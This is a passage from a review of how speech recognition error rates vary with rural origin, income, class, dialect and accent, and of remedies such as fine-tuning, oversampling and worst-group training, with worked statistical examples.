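Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, compared rural and urban speakers directly. They recorded English conversations with 112 Indian school and college students, all second-language speakers, and ran the recordings through systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They at first found that the systems did much worse with the rural students when measured against transcripts written by paid freelancers.

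The researchers then checked the transcripts against the audio. The rural students used more non-standard grammar, such as missing or extra articles, and the transcribers, who were from cities, had corrected it despite instructions not to. The recognisers had mostly written what the students said. An invented example shows the effect on the score:

| | Text | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Student says | she go to the school | – |
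| Recogniser writes | she go to the school | – |
| Transcriber's version | she goes to school | 2 errors in 4 words, 50% |
| Corrected reference | she go to the school | 0 errors in 5 words, 0% |

After two rounds of correction, which also restored fillers and broken-off words, the difference in error rates between rural and urban students disappeared, and only the rural students' rates had improved.

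The paper gives neither the number of rural students nor a statistical test, so a modest gap could remain. Its speakers were also students using a second language, who may have little in common with older villagers speaking their first. But in any study of this kind, transcribers who tidy up non-standard speech can make a rural gap appear where the recogniser has made no mistake.

### How few direct comparisons there are

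Few studies outside the United States appear to compare rural and urban speakers of the same language. Researchers more often report results by region or dialect. The German dialect dataset groups Whisper's errors by how the speech differs from standard German, and *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) reports errors by variety. In the Chinese test, the three leading systems substituted 24 to 32% of characters in Hakka and 15 to 18% in the Shanxi variety, but both varieties are spoken in cities as well as villages.

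Norway looks like a good place for such a comparison because, according to *Whispering in Norwegian* (2024), it has no official spoken standard and people use their dialects even in parliament and on the news. In *Boosting Norwegian Automatic Speech Recognition*, de la Rosa, Braaten and colleagues (2023) found virtually no difference in error rates between regions. But their speakers were reading from a script in Bokmål, the more common of the two written standards, which leaves little room for dialect grammar or vocabulary. They also warn that the regions in their data do not reflect the diversity of Norwegian dialects.

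Their best systems had a WER of 5.8% on parliamentary speech transcribed in Bokmål and 11.5% on speech transcribed in Nynorsk, the other written standard, which is close to many rural dialects. The difference does not measure a rural gap either, because the two figures come from different models and different speeches, and Nynorsk made up only about an eighth of the parliamentary training data.

Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) compared recordings of children in rural communities with recordings from English-speaking cities to test software that labels who is talking. The groups differed in language and recording device as well as place, and the paper reports that it cannot separate these effects.

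Rural recordings can also be noisier. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) found that 12.3% of its Odia farm recordings had high noise levels, compared with 2.8% of the Hindi ones, and partly attributes Odia's higher error rates to this. Other people were often talking in the background. In languages where this was common, separating the voices and keeping the best match cut the WER by up to 66%, without changing how the system handled dialect.

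## Why errors follow income, schooling and class

A low income might lead to more recognition errors in several ways. People with less money may speak in noisier places, use a more local variety, own a cheaper phone, have a worse internet connection or have less practice with voice systems. Each cause would need a different remedy, and a gap in error rates between richer and poorer speakers does not show which is responsible.

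### Class and local speech

Schools teach reading and writing in the standard variety, so people who stay in education longer get more practice in it. Some jobs then reward it, such as receptionist or lawyer, where people talk to strangers all day and employers and clients may judge them by how they speak. A bricklayer can do the job just as well in any dialect.

Among neighbours or workmates who all use local speech, switching to the standard can sound like a claim to be better than everyone else there. Peter Trudgill found that many men in Norwich said they used local pronunciations more often than they did. He took this as a sign that local forms had a "covert prestige" that people would not usually admit to.

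William Labov measured the link between class and pronunciation in New York in 1962, for *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores*. He asked staff in three stores for directions to a department on the fourth floor, then pretended not to have heard, so each person would say "fourth floor" twice. In New York the prestigious pronunciation had an audible "r" in both words. At Saks, the most expensive store, 62% of 68 employees pronounced the "r" at least some of the time. At Macy's, which was mid-priced, 51% of 125 did, and at S. Klein, the cheapest, 20% of 71 did.

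The sales staff did similar jobs, so pay is unlikely to explain the differences directly. Labov thought that they borrowed prestige from their customers. In the two cheaper stores, staff also pronounced the "r" in "floor" more often the second time, when speaking more carefully. The prestige of this "r" is a local convention, since speakers of Received Pronunciation, a prestigious accent in England, drop it.

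In Newcastle, many recognition errors occurred with the local gliding vowels in words like "say" and "coat", which Serditova and Tang describe as typical of older working-class people. But class itself did not significantly predict errors there, so the evidence linking class to local speech, and local speech to errors, is stronger than the evidence that class affects errors through local speech.

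People adjust their speech to the setting, so a class gap may look smaller in formal interviews or reading aloud than in conversations between friends.

### Phones, noise and connections

*Lahjoita puhetta* ("donate speech") is a collection of Finnish recordings from more than 20,000 volunteers, who used their own phones and computers. *Lahjoita puhetta* (2022) reports a word error rate of 24.6% for phone recordings and 27.3% for computer recordings, although the system was trained on more computer recordings. The suggested reason is that phones have better microphones on average. Phone users may also have differed from computer users in age or in what they talked about.

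The Finnish result shows that the device may matter, but the study did not compare cheap phones with expensive ones, so it does not show that cheap devices cause more errors. The result also suggests that people who own a phone but no computer are not necessarily at a disadvantage.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of poor sound by damaging recordings of American voice commands in controlled ways. This is a stronger test than comparing good and bad recordings of different people, because the speaker and the words stay the same. The table gives the WER of two of the nine systems tested. Qwen3-ASR is a recogniser built around a large language model.

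| Recording | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Strong echo | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Noise as loud as the speech | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| 30% of the sound removed | 33.9% | 36.8% |

An echoing room hardly affected these systems, and even very loud noise added only 3 to 4 percentage points. Losing pieces of the recording was far worse. With 30% of the sound missing, the smallest Whisper model in the test added 51,797 words that nobody had said, mostly by repeating phrases over and over.

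Removing sound only roughly imitates a bad connection. A real connection may lose much less than 30% of the audio, and software that resends lost data will cause a delay instead of a wrong transcript. The experiment therefore shows that dropped audio can cause many errors, but not how often this happens to people with cheap internet access.

Ginjala and colleagues used a second collection of recordings to compare the effects of damaged sound by accent, though not by income. They found that noise can widen an existing gap. With moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones, from 4.6% to 3.9%. If the same happens with local accents in Britain or the United States, a system would make more errors with a working-class speaker in a noisy room than the accent or the noise alone would suggest.

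In very poor recording conditions, most systems had a smaller ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups. A smaller ratio doesn't mean that the systems worked better for any group. Suppose two groups have error rates of 4% and 8% on clear recordings, and 30% and 40% on bad ones. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.33, while the gap grows from 4 to 10 percentage points.

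Noise must also vary with income to explain differences in error rates between income groups. Herron and colleagues mention that low-income speakers in the same collection of voice commands were more likely to have noisy surroundings or old recording equipment. But those speakers did not usually have the highest error rates, so noise cannot be the main reason for the differences between income groups in that collection.

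Practice with voice systems is harder to assess. Regular users may learn to pause after the assistant's name or to avoid phrases it often gets wrong. People who can't afford the devices would have fewer chances to learn this. The collection of voice commands has no data on how often its speakers used such systems, so it can't be used to test whether practice reduces errors.

### Fair-Speech

The voice commands come from Fair-Speech, a dataset that researchers at Meta released so that others could compare error rates between groups of speakers. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe paying 593 people in the United States to record commands on their phones. The dataset has about 26,500 recordings, which average 7.4 seconds. The speakers reported their age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language.

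Veliche and colleagues had participants answer broad prompts in their own words because reading aloud sounds less natural. Participants showed, for example, how they would search for a song or arrange to meet friends. Ginjala and colleagues contradict this description. They state that everyone read the same sentences, and conclude that vocabulary cannot explain any differences. Because participants chose their own words, differences in wording could contribute to the gaps.

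Simple comparisons show a gap for every recorded trait. These are the groups with the lowest and highest WER when Veliche and colleagues tested Whisper large-v2:

| Trait | Lowest WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 46 to 65: 3.7% | 31 to 45: 7.5% |
| Gender | women: 3.9% | men: 7.9% |
| Ethnicity | Asian: 3.7% | Black: 9.5% |
| Income | over $100,000: 3.6% | $50,000 to $100,000: 6.4% |
| First language | not English: 3.8% | English: 6.1% |

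Voices change little in middle age, so it is odd that people aged 31 to 45 had twice as many errors as those aged 46 to 65. Native speakers of English also had more errors than people who learned it later, whereas most studies find the reverse. Herron and colleagues treat such results as a warning that the groups differ in more than the trait under study. For example, the men in Fair-Speech are much more likely to be Black than the women are.

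### The middle-income group

Error rates do not rise or fall steadily with income. Fair-Speech has 335 people with incomes up to $50,000, 217 in the middle group and only 41 above $100,000. The first three rows below are from Veliche and colleagues, and the rest are from Ginjala and colleagues.

| System | Up to $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 30,000 hours of transcribed video | 8.7% | 10.1% | 7.0% |
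| Meta, 2 million hours, mostly untranscribed | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 5.4% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.1% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 4.2% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 30.9% | 34.4% | 30.5% |

The richest group had the lowest error rate with every system in both papers. But the middle group had the highest in three of the four tests by Veliche and colleagues and eight of the nine by Ginjala and colleagues. If low income caused errors through local speech, cheap phones and noise, the poorest group should have had the highest rate. Either income has little effect here, or some other difference between the groups hides its effect.

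Veliche and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of their second system, allowing for variation between speakers. The model put the middle-income group's error rate 20% above the low-income group's, although the raw figures for that system show a lower rate for the middle group. It also put the richest group's rate 28% below the middle group's. These results imply that the richest group's rate was about 14% below the low-income group's. The published comparison puts it 14% above, a difference that is not statistically significant, and may have been reversed by mistake. They say in general terms that the method deals with confounding factors, but the model they describe included only one trait at a time.

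The income categories are crude too. Veliche and colleagues label them "geographic variation", although they are income bands, not places. An income of $60,000 buys much more in rural Mississippi than in San Francisco, and a student from a wealthy family may count as poor. The speakers did not report their schooling or occupation, which are closer to what sociolinguists usually mean by class.

### Comparing speakers who differ in one trait

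Differences in ethnicity between income groups could make their error rates differ even if income had no effect. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 10% for Black speakers and 4% for everyone else, whatever they earn. If half of the middle-income group and a sixth of the high-income group are Black, the average WER will be 7% for the middle-income group and 5% for the high-income group. Ethnicity is then a confounder, a factor that differs between the groups and affects the result without being part of the effect under study.

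Herron and colleagues tried to remove such differences by comparing only groups that match on every trait but one. To study income, for instance, they could take Black women aged 31 to 45 whose first language is English and compare the three income bands among them. For each band they calculated

relative error = 100 × (WER of the band − average WER) / average WER

where the average covers only the matched speakers. They repeated this for the other combinations of traits and tested whether a band's relative error differed from zero overall. They tested Whisper medium and two models of the wav2vec 2.0 type.

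Before matching, error rates differed significantly by all five traits, much as in the original paper. After matching, the differences by age, gender and income were no longer consistent. Women had much higher error rates than men in some combinations and much lower rates in others. Only ethnicity still had a consistent effect, with more errors for Black speakers and fewer for white speakers.

Herron and colleagues concluded that they could reasonably rule out a broad effect of age, gender or socioeconomic background, so they then grouped speakers by first language and ethnicity alone. Black native speakers of English had a higher error rate than every other group on all three systems. Native speakers had a worse average than people who had learned English later because the native group includes the Black speakers. Native speakers of other ethnicities did not have consistently more errors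 than the later learners.

### How many speakers a comparison needs

Whether the missing income effect means anything depends on how small an effect the comparison could have detected. Herron and colleagues' figure of about 35 speakers per group comes from the formula

n = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / δ²

where n is the number of speakers in each group, δ is the gap to detect and σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the researcher is willing to report a gap that does not exist or miss one that does. With the usual choices of 5% and 20%, they are 1.96 and 0.84.

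If σ is 15 percentage points and δ is 10, then n = 2 × 2.80² × 15² / 10², or about 35 speakers. Herron and colleagues also give 35, which is right for a test that allows for a gap in either direction. But the test they describe looks for a gap in one direction only, and would need about 28.

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps need far more people:

| Gap to detect | Speakers needed in each group |
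|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 |
| 5 points | about 140 |
| 3 points | about 390 |
| 2 points | about 880 |

These numbers would be lower for a recogniser whose error rates vary less from speaker to speaker. Halving the standard deviation would divide them by four.

Fair-Speech includes too few high earners to allow reliable detection of a gap as small as the one in the simple comparisons. On the same assumptions, a comparison of all 335 low-income speakers with the 41 high earners could reliably detect only a gap of about 7 points or more. Ginjala and colleagues found a gap of 4 points with Whisper medium, one of the systems that Herron and colleagues used.

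Matching reduces the numbers further. Four age groups, two genders and seven ethnic groups make 56 combinations, without counting first language, so there is fewer than one high earner per combination on average. The ethnic comparison is better supported, because it includes 180 Black and 124 white speakers and the gap is much larger on some systems.

Herron and colleagues set a minimum number of speakers for each combination, but they acknowledge that the results still contain many outliers. According to its caption, their chart of the matched comparisons shows only individually significant differences. One might expect income to produce a small disadvantage in many combinations, and that pattern would be hard to see in such a chart.

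### What the income result can bear

The matched comparison is good evidence that the raw gaps in Fair-Speech are a poor guide to the effect of income. It also makes a very large effect on short phone commands unlikely, but it can't rule out an effect of a few points. Herron and colleagues' statement that income has no broad impact is too strong for a sample with only 41 high earners.

They also removed some of the ways income could affect errors. Before the analysis, they discarded recordings in which the speech was less than ten times as strong as the background noise, along with speakers and recordings that had extreme error rates. If the recogniser makes more errors on poorer people's speech because their homes are noisier, then noise is a mediator, a factor through which income has its effect, and discarding noisy recordings removes part of that effect. Most recordings were clear enough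 to keep, so the loss is probably small, but the speakers discarded for extreme error rates may include the people for whom the recogniser works worst.

Researchers can reasonably discard noisy recordings when testing whether a recogniser handles poorer people's speech less well, but they should keep them when studying whether poorer people get worse transcripts in daily life.

The largest limitation is the kind of speech recorded. A seven-second command, such as a request for a song, leaves little room for dialect grammar or local words, and people may speak more carefully to a device than to a friend. Every speaker could also use a phone to record and submit audio for pay. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a recogniser would handle a long conversation, a call to a benefits office or a person who has never used a voice assistant.

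### Birthplace, location and occupation

*Unveiling Performance Bias in ASR Systems* (Jahan, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested twenty recognisers on four collections of English speech and found differences by occupation, according to Serditova and Tang's summary. For most systems, gender did not significantly predict error rates, and where it did, error rates were usually higher for men. Only one system showed a significant effect of age. These results agree with the matched comparison in Fair-Speech.

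Jahan and colleagues did find notable differences by birthplace, location, native language and occupation, which were clearest between speakers of AAE and of mainstream American English. Occupation is a better guide to class than an income band, so the differences by occupation are some evidence that class matters. But people in different jobs also differ in schooling, ethnicity and where they live, and they may talk about different things. If AAE accounts for much of the pattern, part of the apparent effect of occupation or location could be due to dialect.

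### Why area averages are not enough

Researchers who don't know what each speaker earns may be tempted to use the average income of the speaker's postcode or county. This can show whether a recogniser does worse in poor areas, but it can't show that a person's own income affects their error rate. In the invented example below, income has no effect on anyone:

| Area | Share with high incomes | WER, high incomes | WER, low incomes | Area average |
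|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| B | 30% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The poorer area has twice the error rate, perhaps because people of all incomes there share an accent that the recogniser handles badly. A researcher who had only each area's share of high earners and average error rate would see a strong link between income and errors. Area averages could also hide a link, if low earners had more errors than high earners within every area but the poorer areas happened to have accents that the recogniser handled well.

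Statisticians call this kind of mistaken inference the ecological fallacy. The sociologist W. S. Robinson demonstrated it in 1950 using the 1930 US census. States with a larger share of immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), but individual immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than other people (a correlation of 0.12). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

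*Performance Disparities between Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition (Student Abstract)* reports that the error rates of popular English-language services were related to the political alignment of the speaker's birth country, even after allowing for several linguistic factors. Political alignment does not itself change pronunciation, but it may be correlated with something that does affect errors, such as how much speech the companies had collected from that country.

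To find out whether income matters, researchers would need to ask speakers about their own income, schooling and work, and compare people from the same place. Recording each person's phone model, background noise and number of dialect features would then help to distinguish between the possible causes of errors. An area average is still useful to a council or health service that wants to know where its transcripts are least reliable, since it can identify those places without knowing the cause.

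## Training data, test sets and attempts to close the gap

Recognisers make fewer errors on speech that resembles their training recordings, and most of those recordings come from people who speak a standard variety or one close to it. Training and testing both rely on averages, which give little weight to speakers of other varieties.

### How an average favours the commonest speech

During training, a program compares the recogniser's output with the transcript of each recording, calculates a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the model to lower the average. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, write this as

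L = (1/N) · Σ Lₙ

where N is the number of recordings and Lₙ is the loss on the nth. Every recording counts equally, so an accent's influence depends on its share of the recordings. In the invented example below, 99% of them are in a standard accent and 1% in a rural one, and training could produce either of two models.

| | Loss, standard accent | Loss, rural accent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
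| Model A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.105 |
| Model B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.121 |

Training will favour model A, even though model B is three times as good for the rural speakers and only slightly worse for everyone else. A model with enough capacity to learn both accents well avoids this trade-off, which is one reason to expect larger models to help.

Accented speech can also make up too little of a test set to affect the overall score much. VoxPopuli, a multilingual collection of speeches, has about 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, of which 29 hours are accented English. If a recogniser's word error rate on those 29 hours doubled from 10% to 20%, its error rate across the whole collection would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points.

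### What the training data contain

OpenAI has not released Whisper's training recordings, so nobody outside the company can count the dialect speakers in them. Amazon gave a rare figure for its voice assistant, Alexa. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) identified 431 American ZIP codes where the recogniser did badly, and found that they supplied less than 1% of its training data.

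Most of the evidence on shared speech collections concerns grammar. Mojarad and Tang cite earlier work that found invariant "be", "done" for completed actions and "ain't" to be infrequent in Fisher, Switchboard, LibriSpeech and TIMIT, four collections that developers often use for training or testing.

Training text matters too, because some recognisers now contain a large language model. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier over 12 open text collections, and it labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents as AAE. In a version restricted to educational text, the share was 0.0009%. The true share may be lower, because native speakers of AAE checked a sample of the labelled documents from one collection and found features of AAE in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

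Most of the 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than AAE. One list of banned words also changed which kinds of AAE survived. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor", was the most common AAE feature before the filtering and much less prominent after it. A recogniser that learns its wording from such text gets few examples of this feature.

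Older people and those with little schooling are scarce even in collections meant to be inclusive, although they are the most likely to use local speech in places where it is fading. *VAANI* (2026) describes an Indian project with 158,441 speakers, of whom 61% were aged 20 to 30 and fewer than 4% were over 60. Nearly nine in ten had completed tenth grade, twelfth grade or a university degree.

Rural speakers are harder to count because labels usually name only a country or region. *SteerDuplex* (2026) has a collection of nearly 3,000 speakers with labels such as "Southern American" and "Midwestern U.S.", so a farmer in Mississippi and an accountant in Atlanta could both be labeled "Southern American". The paper explicitly does not claim to cover all regional dialects.

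Equal amounts of data do not guarantee equal accuracy. Mojarad and Tang mention a recogniser for Irish that still did better on some dialects than others after training on a balanced set. In Norway, de la Rosa and colleagues had 53 hours of training speech from the Oslo area and 28 from Nordland in the north, yet one of their models had a WER on read speech of 6.7% for Oslo and 5.2% for Nordland.

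### Sixteen systems on eight test sets

Metzger and colleagues tested the common assumption that newer and larger systems will gradually close the gaps. They first looked at the developers' own tests. The technical reports on the systems they chose describe 61 evaluations, counting each test set once per model family, and only 12 of these used a test set that takes accent diversity into account. The tests always included Mainstream American English. Metzger and colleagues say that the developers of three systems, WavLM, MMS and Omnilingual, never tested a range of accents, but their table shows the same for a fourth, SeamlessM4T.

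They then ran 16 systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight datasets that the developers had not used. For each dataset, they calculated the gap in WER between the accent with the highest average and a standard accent, either American or southern English. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish against southern English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented against American English.

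The gap narrowed significantly on only two datasets. On OpenSLR-83, which has native speakers from Britain and Ireland reading aloud, the correlation between release order and the size of the gap was −0.75. On the scripted part of L2-Arctic, whose speakers learned English as a second language, it was −0.60. Even on L2-Arctic, the system that did best with Vietnamese accents had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR-83, the gap grew again with each of the latest releases, and the newest system's gap was 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period.

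Metzger and colleagues also looked at every case in which a later system did worse than an earlier one. The average setback was larger for the minority accent than for the standard one in all eight datasets, and significantly larger in six. The largest setback was 65 points, between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS.

That increase is less alarming than it sounds, because Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, not to replace Whisper, and Whisper users did not have to switch. With 16 systems, a correlation must reach about −0.5 to be significant, so a modest narrowing of the gap on the other six datasets could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison is especially weak for the unscripted part of L2-Arctic, which has 22 recordings and no native speaker. One of the researchers recorded a single sample to serve as the American standard.

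Most of the varieties tested were second-language accents, so the study bears only indirectly on rural people speaking their first language. OpenSLR-83 is the exception, but its Irish speakers were all men, while half of the southern English samples came from women. Since recognisers often do worse with men, some of the 9 points may be due to the speakers' sex rather than their accent. The study is good evidence that progress on standard benchmarks does not reliably carry over to accents the benchmarks omit, but it does not show whether the same is true of rural speech in places like Tennessee.

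### Newer recognisers on native accents

Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on native accents in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*. They recorded unscripted, role-played calls in 14 accents of English and tested 12 open recognisers, some built around large language models. The recordings were previously unpublished, so the systems cannot have trained on them. The table shows the WER for some of the accents.

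| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Whisper large-v3 | Average of 12 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| General American | 5.0% | 9.9% | 7.1% |
| Southern American | 6.4% | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Irish | 6.6% | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| African American | 7.2% | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| British | 9.2% | 16.6% | 11.7% |
| Welsh | 9.5% | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 17.3% | 14.1% |

Qwen3-ASR, the most accurate system overall, had a smaller gap in error rate between Scottish and General American than Whisper (6.1 points against 7.4), but a larger ratio (2.2 against 1.7). Beck and colleagues conclude that a better average does not automatically make a system robust to accents. They illustrate this with relative gaps of 26% for one system and 48% for another, which seem to be slips. In their table, the worst accent had 2.26 times the error rate of the best with the first system and 2.48 times with the second.

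Each accent was represented by 10 to 16 people, so small differences, such as the 1.4-point gap for Southern speech, could come from a few individuals. Nine of the ten African American speakers were women, and none of the Southerners was under 30.

The Scottish result also depends on the test. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) had 90 people read banking questions aloud for the British bank NatWest, then added noise, echo and telephone effects to the recordings. In eight of eleven configurations, the Scottish group had fewer recognition errors than the southern English group. The speakers were reading prompts rather than improvising, which may explain the difference.

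In one of the exceptions, Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 11.4% for the Scottish speakers when it received each recording whole, and 22.2% when it received the audio in one-second pieces, as a live assistant might. For the southern English speakers, the WER rose only from 11.8% to 12.9%. Haq and colleagues attribute accent gaps to training data rather than system design, but here the model and its training were the same and only the method of feeding in the audio changed.

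Some recent results are much better. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports error rates in the low single digits on accented English for GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 3 Pro and Whisper large-v3, although no system tested got below 18.2% on English-speaking children. However, a single figure for "accented English" can be misleading. According to *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), grouping native regional accents with non-native speech hides the real gap, because the native accents are easier. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) separates the accents, with ten hours each of Scottish and five other varieties, and still finds substantial gaps between standard and accented English.

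### Fine-tuning on Southern speech

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune an existing recogniser on the speech it handles badly. *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings* (Coats, 2026) does this with interviews from the Linguistic Atlas of the Gulf States, which fieldworkers recorded across the American South between the late 1960s and 1983. The cleaned collection has 344 hours of speech from 139 speakers. Coats fine-tuned six sizes of Whisper on it and tested them on held-out Southern interviews, part of CORAAL, and recordings of Southerners reading sentences for Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings.

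| Whisper model | Southern interviews | CORAAL | Southern readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 22.6% | 27.1% | 7.6% |
| Small, fine-tuned | 14.3% | 25.5% | 9.2% |
| Large-v3, original | 18.5% | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Large-v3, fine-tuned | 11.8% | 19.1% | 6.5% |

Fine-tuning reduced WER on the Southern interviews by an average of 37%, and by about the same proportion for every size of model. When a man said "that's about all I growed", the original large model transcribed the last word as "grew", while the fine-tuned one kept "growed". When another speaker answered a question with "iodine", the original model transcribed it as "I don't".

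The 37% gain overstates the improvement a new speaker could expect. Coats divided the recordings by segment, not by person, so the same voices, microphones and interviewers probably appear in both the training and the test data. Part of the gain probably also comes from the model learning the transcribers' habits, such as writing "um" and "mm-kay", which the original model tends to leave out.

CORAAL is a fairer test because its speakers are different, and the large model's WER on it fell by 17%. Coats suggests that the training carried over because Southern speech and AAE share features such as the lost glide in "ride". But CORAAL also consists of interviews with word-for-word transcripts, so a better match in style could account for part of the gain.

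Fine-tuning made five of the six models worse on read sentences, even though the readers were also Southerners. The models had adapted to old recordings of conversation as well as to an accent. Whisper's failure on the Princeville film after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on CORAAL was a more severe case of the same risk.

### Fine-tuning on Scottish telephone calls

Torgbi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Whisper large-v3, one on 47 hours of calls to the advice charity in north-east Scotland and the other on 46 hours of calls to the housing association in the south-east.

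| Model | Studio recordings | North-east calls | South-east calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 3.6% | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuned on north-east calls | 4.0% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuned on south-east calls | 4.0% | 30.8% | 17.3% |

Each model made 22 to 29% fewer errors on calls to the organisation it had trained on, but only 6 to 8% fewer on calls to the other. Differences between the two regions' dialects could explain the gap, but so could the topics and the advisers' stock phrases. Measuring how much of the gain came from learning Scottish speech would require a third model, fine-tuned on English callers with similar problems.

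Part of the slight rise in errors on the studio recordings is harmless. The fine-tuned models wrote "whiskey" for "whisky", and they kept a reader's self-correction, "in trough sorry trough configurations", which the reference transcript had tidied. But they also made new mistakes. They transcribed "snowing in Copenhagen" as "now ending in Copenhagen" and "making a phone call to Courtney" as "making a phone call to court name". The second mistake probably comes from the 47 hours of legal and financial advice used for fine-tuning.

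Haq and colleagues got smaller gains from the same approach. After they fine-tuned a live-speech recogniser on British banking calls, its overall WER fell from 18.2% to 16.1% and the spread between accent groups narrowed from 2.3 to 1.5 points. With a second recogniser, the spread narrowed from 2.7 to 1.7 points, but the overall WER hardly changed and errors rose slightly for people with non-British accents.

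### Oversampling by place or by voice

A developer who already has some speech from a badly served group can use it more often in training. Dheram and colleagues tried this with Alexa. They did not know their customers' backgrounds, so they used census data to find ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one demographic category. They chose the category with the lowest recogniser confidence but do not name it.

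They then raised these areas' share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%, using transcripts from a stronger recogniser because human transcription would have cost too much. A second remedy gave the model an extra input identifying each speaker's group, without changing the data. This simple form of accent-aware training lets the model interpret the same sound differently for different groups. The table sets the better-served group's errors before any change at 100.

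| Training | Better-served group | Badly served group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 156 |
| Oversampling | 102 | 148 |
| Group label as input | 102 | 141 |
| Both | 102 | 142 |

The group label worked better than oversampling, and combining the two gave no further gain. Dheram and colleagues attribute this to the ZIP codes. When they trained a classifier to recognise the badly served group by sound, it assigned only 40% of the oversampled recordings to that group. Many people in those areas evidently did not speak as the label implied, so the extra data taught the model the wrong association. A label for rural postcodes would have the same problem wherever commuters and newcomers live beside people with local accents.

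Speakers can be grouped by voice instead of by ZIP code. Dheram and colleagues converted each speaker's voice into a list of numbers, sorted the speakers into 50 clusters and selected the 10% of clusters with the lowest confidence. The WER of this group was 65% higher than everyone else's, compared with 42% higher for the group chosen by ZIP code. They did not know what the speakers in the voice-based group had in common, and they did not test any remedy on it.

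Three people transcribed each recording separately, and all three disagreed on 26% of recordings from the badly served ZIP codes and 17% of the rest. Oversampling can therefore repeat wrong transcripts as well as unfamiliar speech, and a stronger recogniser that makes the same mistakes will pass them on to any model trained on its output.

Privacy rules can prevent researchers from grouping speakers by location or voice. *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (2023) had to look for another way to form clusters because it could not use ZIP codes or derive voice profiles from what people said to an assistant.

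### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach changes the average itself. In group distributionally robust optimisation, the program calculates the loss for each accent separately and works on the largest:

L = max over g of L(g)

where L(g) is the average loss for accent g. In the earlier example, model A would score 0.60 and model B 0.20, so training would now favour B.

Swain and colleagues compared the two objectives on conversations in 26 second-language accents, averaging the WER over accents so that each counted equally.

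| Whisper large | Average WER | Gap between best and worst accent |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.3% | 114.0 points |
| Ordinary average loss | 26.7% | 30.1 points |
| Worst group only | 33.3% | 37.6 points |
| Combination of four objectives | 24.1% | 30.8 points |

Training for the worst group alone gave a higher error rate and a wider gap than ordinary fine-tuning. The whole collection has only 40 hours of conversation, so the worst accent at a given point in training may have just a handful of difficult recordings, and focusing on it could teach the model little about the other accents. The combined objective did better, but ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement. The starting error rate of 58.3% is suspiciously high for a model that gets about 23% on CORAAL, so the size of the total improvement is doubtful. On a medium-sized model from Meta, by contrast, the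 worst-group objective cut the average error rate from 40.5% to 26.8%.

The method requires a group label for each speaker. According to a survey, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), developers without such labels can use clusters of similar-sounding recordings instead. This would work for rural dialects only if the clusters matched dialect rather than age, sex or the make of phone.

### Adapting to one speaker

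Developers can also adapt a recogniser to a single person. The user reads known sentences or corrects some transcripts, and the program adjusts the model, or a small component added to it, to that voice. This adaptation works without identifying the person's dialect, and it also covers personal habits such as Matthew's blurred articulation in the Leicester and Bradford recordings.

Dialect studies have seldom isolated the benefit of adapting a system to an individual speaker. In Coats's test, the gain was about twice as large on familiar voices as on the unfamiliar voices of CORAAL, which hints at a benefit, but the recordings also differed in other ways. Adaptation suits someone who dictates every day, but not someone who calls a housing office once. It also requires the most corrections from the people whose transcripts are worst.

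### Will scale close the gap?

One view is that developers need no special remedy, because a larger and more varied training set will contain more of every dialect and a larger model has the capacity to learn them all. If so, gaps should shrink from one generation of models to the next, even for varieties that nobody targeted. The opposing view is that a rare variety stays rare in a bigger sample of the same sources. Gaps should then persist or fluctuate until someone adds the missing speech, and a modest amount of it should reduce them more than a great deal of general data would.

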